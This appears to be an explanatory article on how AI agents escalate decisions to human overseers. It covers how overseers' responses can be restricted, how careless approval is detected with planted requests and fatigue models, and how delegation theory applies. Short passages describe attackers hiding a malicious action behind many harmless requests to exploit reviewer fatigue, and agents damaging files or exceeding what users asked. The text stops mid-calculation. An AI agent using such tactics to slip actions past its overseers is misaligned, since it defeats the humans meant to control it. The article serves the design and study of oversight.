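# Restricting the choices of a human overseer when an AI system escalates a decision

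## Escalations and the responses an overseer can give

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, such as a payment system, a database or an email account. For some actions, operators usually require the agent, or the software that governs it, to stop and ask a person to decide. This is called an escalation, and the person is the overseer. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs.

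Some oversight rules let the overseer give any answer. Others limit the overseer to a fixed list of answers, require a written reason for certain answers, or send the decision to someone more senior. Discretion is the overseer's freedom to choose a response based on their own judgment of the case, and a restriction is a rule that narrows that freedom. Hospitals and nuclear-weapons crews have worked under such restrictions for decades. Designers of AI agents now write them into software, sometimes as a single line of configuration.

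### One escalation, from pause to payment

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an invoice for €18,400, matches it to an order and prepares a payment. The amount exceeds the company's €10,000 limit for automatic payments, and the supplier's bank details have changed since last month.

An escalation begins with a pause. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the guide to an open-source framework for building agents, describes a check that happens after the model has proposed its actions and before any of them runs. The framework compares each proposed action with a list that the designer wrote, saves the agent's state and waits. A payment ceiling is only one possible trigger. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds requests from an uncertain agent, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when behaviour looks unusual or costs mount. *A Five-Plane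 Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an escalation by the fact that execution resumes only once a higher authority responds. That authority can also be a more privileged agent or an external workflow, but the cases below all involve a person.

The request now reaches the accounts manager. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every such request include the decision's owner, the stakes, the supporting evidence, the available options, a recommended action, the reason automation cannot decide, what is on hold, and what will release it. For the invoice, the manager should at least see the old and new bank accounts side by side. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists showing reviewers only the proposed action as a common mistake, because the review then becomes a formality.

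When the overseer answers, software checks the answer before acting on it. The answer must be one of the permitted responses, which are the answers the protocol accepts for that escalation. It may also have to come from an authorised person while the request is still open. In LangChain's newer mode, each pause includes a machine-readable description of the answers it accepts. If an answer doesn't match, the framework returns an error without saving anything, and the overseer can try again. Once an answer passes, the software carries it out and the agent resumes.

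A design error at this last stage can cancel the overseer's decision. LangChain lets designers attach a test that decides which calls need review, such as payments above €10,000, and the framework runs that test again when the agent resumes. If the second result differs, the tool runs and the framework ignores the overseer's answer, even a rejection. For example, if the test converts dollars to euros at the current exchange rate and the rate changes before the agent resumes, the agent could pay an invoice close to the €10,000 limit after the manager had refused it.

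### The usual responses

Protocols use different names, but eight responses cover most of what an overseer might want to do with the invoice:

- Approve: the agent makes the payment as proposed.
- Approve with limits: the agent may pay within bounds that the manager adds, for instance only today.
- Edit: the manager corrects the payment, perhaps by restoring the old bank account, and the corrected version goes ahead.
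- Choose another action: the agent writes to the supplier's known contact to confirm the new account.
- Refuse: the payment does not happen, and the agent carries on with its other work.
- Stop the agent: the whole session ends, including work on invoices that nobody questioned.
- Postpone: the manager asks for more time, and the payment stays on hold.
- Refer: the manager passes the decision to someone else, such as the finance director.

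A careless log can make an overseer's silence look like a response. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for structuring shared work between people and agents, treats "I should not decide this" as its own event, distinct from a timeout or a failure. Without that distinction, an auditor cannot tell whether a manager declined to judge or was away.

### Ways to restrict a response

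A designer can remove one of the overseer's possible responses. For example, the company might bar the overseer from approving any payment to an account less than 30 days old. This is a hard stop, a block that the overseer cannot override or can override only with a third party's permission.

A condition keeps a response available but requires the overseer to do something first, such as give a written reason or wait an hour. The mildest condition is a soft stop, a warning that the overseer can dismiss without anyone else's approval, sometimes after giving a reason. An override means going ahead despite a warning, a block or a recommendation.

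Reservation means that only another person may give a particular response. For example, the accounts manager may refuse the payment, but only the finance director may approve it. Under a forced referral, the first overseer can neither approve nor refuse the action and must pass the decision to a named person or body. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before the action goes ahead.

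The remaining tool is a time limit with a default, which sets what happens if nobody answers. AWS advises designers to send an unanswered request to secondary reviewers or management, or to use a safe default, typically blocking the operation. If the default were approval, a payment would go through without review whenever the manager didn't answer in time.

Designers can combine these tools and apply them to one response while leaving the others free. They can also add an emergency exception, which lets the overseer bypass a restriction in urgent cases. Each use is recorded, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

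### A written protocol: the Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) works out such rules in great detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has one author and no IETF endorsement, and the IETF's record of the June 2026 version lists it as an individual submission outside any publication stream. The September 2026 version reports no trial with real overseers, so it offers a worked example of rules but no evidence about their effects.

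Sato places enforcement in a component outside the agent, so that the agent cannot skip an escalation. While an escalation is open, the component rejects every attempt to change the object in question, here the invoice, but the agent may keep reading and planning. The overseer has six responses: approve, approve with constraints, redirect to another action, terminate the session, defer, and approve with payment. The component rejects any other answer. "Approve with payment" grants the agent more of its own resources, such as computing budget, and does not refer to paying suppliers. It is valid only for three of the ten triggers, those that concern running short of such resources.

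Three of the usual responses have no direct equivalent among the six. An overseer cannot edit the payment, although constraints or a redirect may achieve something similar. An overseer also cannot refer the case to a colleague; the component moves to the next person on a list when the first does not answer in time or delivery fails. Plain refusal exists only in two special requests, one for clarification and one for confirmation before an action, and Sato marks its status as unsettled. The manager can therefore refuse the invoice payment if the company flags payments as needing confirmation. But if the company routes large payments to a human through its general policy, a manager who wants to refuse must name a different action, end the session with a written safety reason, or let the request time out.

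In this protocol, the component checks a payment against the operator's rules even after the manager approves it, and a denial at that check overrides the approval. Sato argues that different authorities should decide whether an action suits the circumstances and whether the rules permit it. The drawback is that a payment can fail even when the manager has just telephoned the supplier and confirmed the new account, because company policy may forbid payments to accounts that its database lists as unverified.

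Approval with constraints adds facts to the information that the policy software reads. This does not ensure that an added fact can only narrow what the agent may do, which depends on how the operator wrote the policy. The constraints can also expire, and the draft is unclear about what happens then. According to one sentence, late actions are evaluated without the constraints, but another provides an error code for actions rejected because the window has closed. An auditor would need to check which happens in a given implementation to a payment that the manager approved "for today only".

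Each overseer may postpone a given escalation only once. They must give a reason, and the extension cannot exceed the original time limit. If an overseer redirects the system to an alternative action that policy forbids, they may submit a new decision in the same escalation.

In medicine, aviation and nuclear work, Sato requires the overseer to write a rationale for every approval, and the component rejects any approval that lacks one. Operators cannot drop or narrow these three domains, and they must send such cases to the people with the highest authority. The draft forbids the component to judge the quality of the text, so it checks only that the overseer has filled in the fields and would accept a rationale such as "Looks fine".

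The overseer also signs each decision cryptographically, and the component accepts it only from a listed person and only while the escalation is open. The signature covers the escalation's identifier, the person, the decision and the time. It does not cover the amount or the bank account, which sit in the request that the component signs separately. An auditor who wants proof that the manager approved this particular payment has to verify both signatures together. (The draft also defines a readiness score, which can suspend approvals from an overseer who appears tired.)

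### What agent platforms allow

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents, offers two forms of human validation. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an assistant that books leave for employees. With user confirmation, the employee sees the proposed request and answers yes or no. With return of control, the agent passes the request to the surrounding application, which can let the employee edit it in a form and then carries it out itself.

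An overseer who can edit a proposed action, rather than only approve or reject it, can enter values that the agent has not checked. In AWS's example, the agent checks a request for three days' leave against a balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100. The agent checked only the old figure, so the application has to check the new one. The same problem arises if an accounts manager types an extra zero into the invoice.

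LangChain defines four responses (approve, edit, reject and respond) and lets the designer choose which ones each tool accepts. Its sample code allows all four for writing files but only approve and reject for running database commands. Its guide advises overseers to keep edits small, since a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once.

| Response | HEM draft | Bedrock user confirmation | LangChain |
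|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve with limits | Yes | Not built in | Not built in |
| Edit | No direct equivalent | No; return of control permits it | Yes, if the designer allows it |
| Choose another action | Yes | Not built in | Through feedback on a rejection |
| Refuse | In two request types only | Yes | Yes, if the designer allows it |
| Stop the agent | Yes, with a written reason | Not built in | Not built in |
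| Postpone | Once per person | Left to the application | The request waits until someone answers |
| Refer | No response for it | Left to the application | Not built in |

Some response options can be removed with almost no loss to the overseer. LangChain's "respond" option is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and the model receives the person's message as the tool's successful result. LangChain therefore warns against using it to refuse an action. If a manager typed "do not pay this" into that field, the agent would receive the refusal marked as a success. Removing "respond" from payment tools prevents this confusion and takes away nothing useful to the manager.

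Other responses also cover later actions. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation of another toolkit for building agents, describes a "trust" answer that approves the current call and skips the prompt for every later call to the same tool in that session. An overseer who answered "trust" for a €40 invoice would not be asked about the €18,400 one later in the session. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work but wants each one tied to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and advises against approving a whole type of operation.

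### Protection and lost judgment

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human decisions because only humans have some of the relevant information. A user's instruction is often imprecise, and no model can recover a preference or boundary that the user never expressed. Their other evidence, the adoption of approval prompts across the industry, is weaker because it doesn't show how well overseers decide. But they also write that a single request to restructure some code can produce dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". Rubber-stamping is approving a request without examining it, and approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up.

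A restriction guards against these failures and against an overseer who has been threatened or deceived, but it also blocks an overseer who is right. For example, a company might bar approval of payments to accounts less than 30 days old. This rule saves the company €18,400 when a manager on the fortieth request of the morning might otherwise approve a forged invoice. But it also stops a legitimate payment when the supplier has changed banks, the manager has confirmed the change by telephone, and the factory needs the parts by Monday. The designer has to write the rule before either invoice arrives.

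The restriction's value therefore depends on how often the manager would have been wrong, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the manager's knowledge can inform the decision in another way. Reserving approval for the finance director could also prevent a careless approval, provided the director checks more carefully than the manager did. The genuine supplier might then wait an hour instead of a month.

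## Detecting careless approval and limiting it

Before a company restricts its accounts manager's approvals, it needs to know how often the manager approves payments they should have refused. It can't learn this from the log of answers alone.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent sends the manager 1,000 payment requests and 20 of them (2%) are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 980, or 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but will probably catch none of the bad ones. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, only two points above the perfect reviewer's.

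Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because it would be ideal if 3% of the commands were dangerous and users refused exactly those. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do sometimes disagree with it. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure carelessness either.

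A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from coding agents. Across 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the same repositories, approvals of changes written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall. But the agents received updates during those months, and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so reviewers may have approved more because the code was better.

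### Time, comments and written reasons

Yu and colleagues also counted the reviewers' comments on specific lines of code. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, these fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. A fall in comments is better evidence of carelessness than a rise in approvals, although good code also needs fewer comments.

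In their data, however, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A company that treated elapsed time as a sign of care would have concluded that its reviewers had become more thorough, but the pull requests probably spent most of those hours in a queue. It is better to log how long the overseer has the request open on screen and which pieces of evidence they open.

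Even then, a short approval time is better evidence of carelessness than a long one is of care. Nobody can compare two bank accounts in one second, but a request may stay open for five minutes only because the manager was on the telephone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that time is not always a reliable guide to accuracy even when people do read the request. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it has quietly built from the raw invoices. The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen.

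| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

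Volunteers with the plain log took the longest to answer, yet they approved more unsafe requests than those whose screen stated the consequence. With only 20 people per screen, the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger. A manager who answers in 16 seconds may therefore be reading everything on the screen and still lack the fact needed to judge the request.

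Written reasons have a similar weakness, since software like Sato's would accept "Looks fine". A reason is better evidence of care when it includes something the overseer could learn only by checking, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the new account.

Asking overseers how carefully they read gives another weak signal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

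Each sign of careless approval has an innocent explanation, so a company should collect several. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of agent-assisted programming, notes that a long exchange with an agent can still consist of unthinking requests for corrections. The study therefore combined task results, gaze, physiological signals and participants' own ratings. Few companies could justify tracking the gaze of their accounts staff, but they can test the staff directly.

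### Planted requests

A planted request is a bad request that the company inserts on purpose. For example, the company could add an invoice whose bank account number differs from the genuine one by two digits. If the manager approves it, the software withholds the payment and tells the manager what they missed.

Suppose the manager catches 35 of 50 planted invoices, or 70%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 0.065. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points either way, so the manager's true catch rate probably lies between 57% and 83%. If 20 of the next 1,000 real requests are bad and resemble the planted ones, between three and nine will get past the manager.

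Small tests can mislead. A manager whose true catch rate is 55% will catch five out of five planted cases in about one test in 20. Estimating the catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 323 planted cases. At 40 requests a day, with one planted case in every 50 requests, even 50 planted cases take about three months, and the manager's habits may change in that time. The company can get an answer sooner by pooling results across a team, but the average may hide one person who approves everything.

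The company must also count the legitimate requests that the manager refuses, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted request. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for airport screeners, who can be right or wrong about both harmless and dangerous bags. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment showed a less extreme form of this trade-off. If their rates held for 1,000 requests with 20 bad ones, reviewers using the best screen would stop about six more bad requests than those using the short description, but would also refuse about 57 more legitimate ones.

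Those rates probably wouldn't hold for an overseer of a reliable agent, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while nearly all of a reliable agent's requests are fine. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which searchers detected fewer targets when, for example, 2% of images contained one instead of 50%. The searchers also raised fewer false alarms, decided faster that nothing was there, and looked at fewer objects in each image.

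Airports respond by using software to project recorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three uses for these fake threats: making targets less rare, giving screeners prompt feedback, and measuring their performance. The suggestion that the feedback improves detection is based on general research about feedback and motivation, which is weaker evidence than a direct trial. Realism matters because a screener who learns to recognise the projected images can score well on them and still miss a real weapon. Similarly, if a company always tests its reviewers with the same kind of forged invoice, they could learn to spot that kind and still miss others.

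The largest planted test of people supervising a coding agent comes from Anthropic. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%, plus or minus about two points) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that the check missed.

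Anthropic sells the automated check, and it published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Their catch rate was far below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved with a short description. The tasks differ, but the rarity of the dangerous prompt may explain part of the gap.

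Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planted tests and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also worry about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company flags decisions made within ten seconds can wait a little longer before approving, without checking any more carefully.

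### Sending fewer requests

People who get too many approval requests may switch them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Failures in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set up automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do, as when a user approves "python3 setup.py" without seeing the script inside. Some cases involved both. People rarely publish reports about uneventful sessions, so these counts help explain how damage happens but can't show how often reviewers fail.

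Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when requests use up a reviewer's attention. The model's reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, C. After that, each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

With C set to 25, the reviewer is fully reliable on the 25th request, 60% reliable on the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onward. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that an automated guard had scored for risk. When the guard escalated all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it escalated only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. Across the three values of C that Turan tried, the safest share to escalate was between 64% and 72%.

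A company shouldn't copy those percentages. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so a guard for ordinary invoices would escalate far fewer actions. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it on people, and the conclusion that too many escalations reduce safety depends on that assumption. The model is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit fatigue. In one simulation, the attacker hid a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, because the reviewer was tired. When the guard escalated only 26% of them, the reviewer stayed alert and the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions.

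Software can approve routine requests so that the overseer reviews fewer. Anthropic's automated check does this for Claude Code and returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

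Zhong and colleagues reduce approval requests by making actions reversible. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer, and the user reviews them together at the end before making them permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In another 11 tasks, the researchers hid destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and undid them in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This approach can't reverse a leak or a completed payment, so YoloFS still requires the user's permission before an agent reads sensitive files. An invoice agent could prepare 30 payments for one review, as long as no money moves until the manager has seen the list.

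Users can also write rules in advance, but an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason for caution. The analysis covered 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied each action. A second saw only the actions that a model had passed on to them. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

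The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But participants who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the seven excessive actions than those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The model's filtering didn't help either. It cut the prompts to ten and still showed participants all seven excessive actions, but they blocked only 54% of them, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action.

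Showing people fewer prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they pay closer attention to the ones that remain. The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about dangerous requests. First, some of the excessive actions were ones people might welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 participants who judged every action individually let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Second, Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The clearest protection came from the 16 "never" rules, which blocked 31 excessive actions without any further decision.

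### Caps and forced pauses

A cap limits how many requests an overseer may approve in an hour. It guards against the decline that Anthropic found during long sessions, when testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, a cap of 50 would at best keep the refusal rate near 17%, which means reviewers would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

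A cap also needs a rule for the requests above it. Suppose 47 requests arrive in 90 minutes and the manager may approve 20 an hour. The manager can approve 30 in that time, and the other 17 need another 51 minutes. If unanswered requests expire, the cap means that late arrivals are refused automatically. Attackers could also exploit the cap by sending a flood of trivial requests to use up the manager's approvals before an urgent one arrives. The company can reduce that risk by giving large payments their own allowance.

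A forced pause can apply to one decision or to a whole session. A delay on each decision stops reflexive clicking but can't supply missing information. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw the consequence explained on screen approved fewer unsafe requests than those who read the log, even though they spent less time. A manager who faces an uninformative prompt for 30 seconds will mostly learn to wait out the delay. The delay is better justified when the manager can use it to check something, such as the supplier's record.

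Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks between sessions and rotation between tasks. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, along with a check on long runs of approvals by the same person. Neither group tested these measures on people who approve agents' actions. In Turan's formula, reliability never recovers, so the formula can't help set the length of a break.

### Bulk and permanent approval

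A manager who selects 30 requests and clicks "approve all" may not have read any of them. A manager who reviews 30 prepared payments as a list, however, sees the amounts and recipients side by side and can remove a payment. A ban on bulk approval should therefore cover the button that approves unread requests but still allow a combined review.

Permanent approval is more dangerous because it also covers future requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned off the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and nothing reduces them.

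Software that learns from past answers can create the same problem without anyone clicking "always". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the manager has approved 40 invoices from one supplier without reading them, the agent has no good reason to pay the 41st automatically.

A complete ban on standing permission also has a drawback, because it brings back the volume of prompts that led users in Zhong and colleagues' reports to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's automated mode keeps narrow permissions but ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. A company could similarly let the manager approve a monthly rent payment in advance, as long as the permission names the landlord's account, sets a maximum amount and expires after a year.

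### The readiness score and the approval lock

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism combines several signs of carelessness into a "Human Readiness Score" between 0 and 1. Before accepting an approval, the protocol's enforcement software rates the overseer from 0 to 1 on five measures. It then averages the ratings with these default weights:

- Speed (0.25): 1 when the overseer takes as long as is usual for them in that session, falling to 0 at three seconds.
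- Variety (0.20): this loses a tenth for each identical decision in a row, and reaches 0 after ten.
- Reasons (0.20): the share of recommended written reasons that the overseer supplied.
- Session length (0.20): 1 during the first quarter of the permitted session, falling to 0 when the limit has passed.
- Strain (0.15): this loses a third for each of three signs, which are erratic response times, negative wording in the written reasons, and the overseer's own report of strain.

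Suppose the manager has just approved ten payments in a row in under three seconds each. The manager has supplied half of the recommended reasons, is far enough into the session to score 0.5 for length, and shows no sign of strain. The score is:

(0.25 × 0) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 1) = 0.35

This is below the default floor of 0.40. A lock also requires one of three other warning signs: decision times more than 60% below the session's baseline over the last five approvals, three consecutive approvals in under ten seconds each, or written reasons for fewer than 10% of the approvals that should have them. The manager's rapid approvals meet the second condition. The software then rejects all of the manager's approvals for 30 minutes, a period the operator can set anywhere from ten minutes to 24 hours. The manager can still redirect the agent, end the session or postpone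 a decision. When the lock ends, the software presents the waiting requests again.

Ten correct approvals in a row reduce the variety rating to 0, which puts a careful reviewer of a reliable agent at a disadvantage. That alone can't cause a lock, since a reviewer with full marks on everything else still scores 0.80. But if the reviewer has also worked past the session limit and hasn't written the optional reasons, those two ratings are 0 as well. If the reviewer's decisions usually take 45 seconds and now take 40, the speed rating is about 0.88 and the total is 0.37. The missing reasons also count as the second warning sign, so the software locks out a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every request and has made no mistakes.

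A reviewer who has been careless from the beginning can escape detection. The speed rating compares people with their own baseline, so someone who spends five seconds on every decision gets full marks. If they also type "Looks fine" each time, their reasons rating is 1.

| | Tired manager | Careful reviewer, late in the day | Careless from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Variety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
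| Reasons | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Session length | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Second warning sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approvals locked | Yes | Yes | No |

Sato illustrates the lock with a purchasing agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. After the 40th approval, the software detects that the approver's decision time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three and blocks further approvals, but 40 purchases have already gone ahead. Whether the lock engages here depends on the operator's settings. If the operator allows eight-hour sessions, the length rating is still 1 after 90 minutes, and the score drops below 0.40 only if the approver has supplied less than a quarter of the recommended reasons.

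Sato presents no experiment to support the weights, the floor or the 30 minutes. Operators may adjust all of them within limits, and the draft leaves open how to adapt the thresholds to countries with different workplace health rules. Anthropic's results are consistent with people getting worse during a session, but don't show that half an hour of rest restores their attention.

A company could test the floor with planted requests. It would calculate the score without enforcing the lock, then compare the share of planted requests that overseers catch when their scores are above 0.40 with the share they catch when their scores are below it. If the true catch rates were 70% and 50%, the company would need about 93 planted requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until it has these results, it could respond to a low score by having someone recheck the overseer's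 latest approvals, as in the audits that Yu and colleagues propose. A false alarm would take a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a mistaken lock would hold up every legitimate payment in the manager's queue for half an hour.

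## Working out when fewer choices lead to better decisions

A company can use planted requests to estimate how often its accounts manager makes mistakes. Before restricting the manager, it also needs to know what would happen instead, because a specialist makes mistakes too. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and computer scientists have recently run large experiments on it.

### Delegation theory

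Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom an organisation should give to someone who knows more than it does but may want something different. In the standard version, a manager can see the facts of a case and the company can't. The company can't pay the manager for choosing well and can only decide in advance which choices to allow. (Economists call the manager the "agent", which here means a human, not the AI.) Holmström proved that a best set of permitted choices exists but didn't work out what it looks like (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004, *Relational Delegation*), which later economists did.

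Suppose an AI agent runs out of computing budget and asks for more. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10,000. The manager knows the right amount but always prefers to grant €2,000 more than that, because a generous budget means fewer interruptions. If the company lets the manager choose freely, every grant is €2,000 too high. If the company fixes the grant at €5,000, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about €2,890, which is worse than letting the manager choose.

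A cap does better than either. Write b for the manager's excess and c for the cap, both as fractions of €10,000. The average squared error is then:

(c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term covers requests where the manager gets the amount they want, and the other two cover requests where the cap stops them. The total is smallest when c = 1 − b, so the best cap here is €8,000, and the typical error falls to about €1,710. The best cap falls as the manager's excess grows. Once the excess reaches €5,000, the best cap is also €5,000. The manager then always grants that amount, so the company would get the same result by fixing the amount itself.

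Even the best cap sometimes blocks an amount that both sides would prefer. If the right amount is €9,000, the manager wants to grant €11,000, and the cap is €8,000, both the company and the manager would prefer €9,000 to the capped amount. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the company should keep the cap anyway, because the manager would choose larger amounts too often if they were allowed. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a cap is wrong from one request where it prevented the right answer.

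Many firms cap the size of investments that division managers can approve and send larger ones to senior managers. Alonso and Matouschek found that such caps are best for almost all common distributions of cases if the manager's bias is small. In a later article, *Optimal delegation* (2008), they gave conditions under which the company should permit a single unbroken range of choices, and showed that these conditions hold when the company's and the manager's preferences are close enough.

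To set the cap, however, the company has to know how often each amount is right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not assume it knows this, and looks for the rule with the least bad worst case. By that standard, no fixed list of choices improves on the two extremes of giving the manager the full range or no choice. The company should give the full range if the excess is at most half of that range, and no choice if the excess is larger.

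The company can do better only if it draws the permitted choices partly at random. The best rule always allows a low default amount and always bars the amounts just above it. It sometimes also allows a higher range, with limits that vary at random. With an excess of €5,000, the default is about €4,080 and the barred amounts extend to at least €5,920. A manager who wants slightly more than the default must choose a much larger grant, and will do so only when the need is great. This lowers the typical error in the worst case from €5,000 to €4,080. With an excess of €2,000, the error falls only from €2,000 to €1,982. Few companies would consider that €18 gain worth having to explain random permissions to an auditor, so most would do better to collect data on their requests.

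Two other results concern carelessness. *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) considers a manager who must make an effort to learn the facts. The best set of choices can then leave out the amount the manager would pick without looking, and the amounts around it. If the manager habitually grants €5,000, the company might bar everything from €4,000 to €6,000. A manager who hasn't read the request would then have to risk granting clearly too much or too little, so reading it becomes worth the effort. This works only if the manager minds being wrong. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best arrangement can also require pointless paperwork for some choices. The paperwork wastes time, but a manager will complete it only for a choice they value enough.

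The company must also keep its promise to let delegated decisions stand. Alonso and Matouschek point out that a company that delegates a decision can usually overrule it later. An employee who expects this may act strategically, and the company then loses some of the knowledge that delegation was meant to use. For example, if a company lets a manager approve payments but routinely reverses the approvals, the manager may stop investigating the payments.

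### The cost of a referral

Delegation theory assumes that the manager knows the right answer but prefers a different one. A tired manager who approves a forged invoice has the same goal as the company but makes a mistake. For mistakes like this, the company can compare costs directly.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in a month and 20 of them are harmful. A manager who decides freely approves 12 of the harmful requests and refuses 10 of the 980 sound ones. Under a forced referral, every request goes to a payments specialist, who approves only four harmful requests but refuses 30 sound ones. On average, a harmful approval costs €500, a wrongful refusal costs €5, and each referral takes €2 of the specialist's time. The monthly losses are:

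Manager: (12 × 500) + (10 × 5) = €6,050

Specialist: (4 × 500) + (30 × 5) + (1,000 × 2) = €4,150

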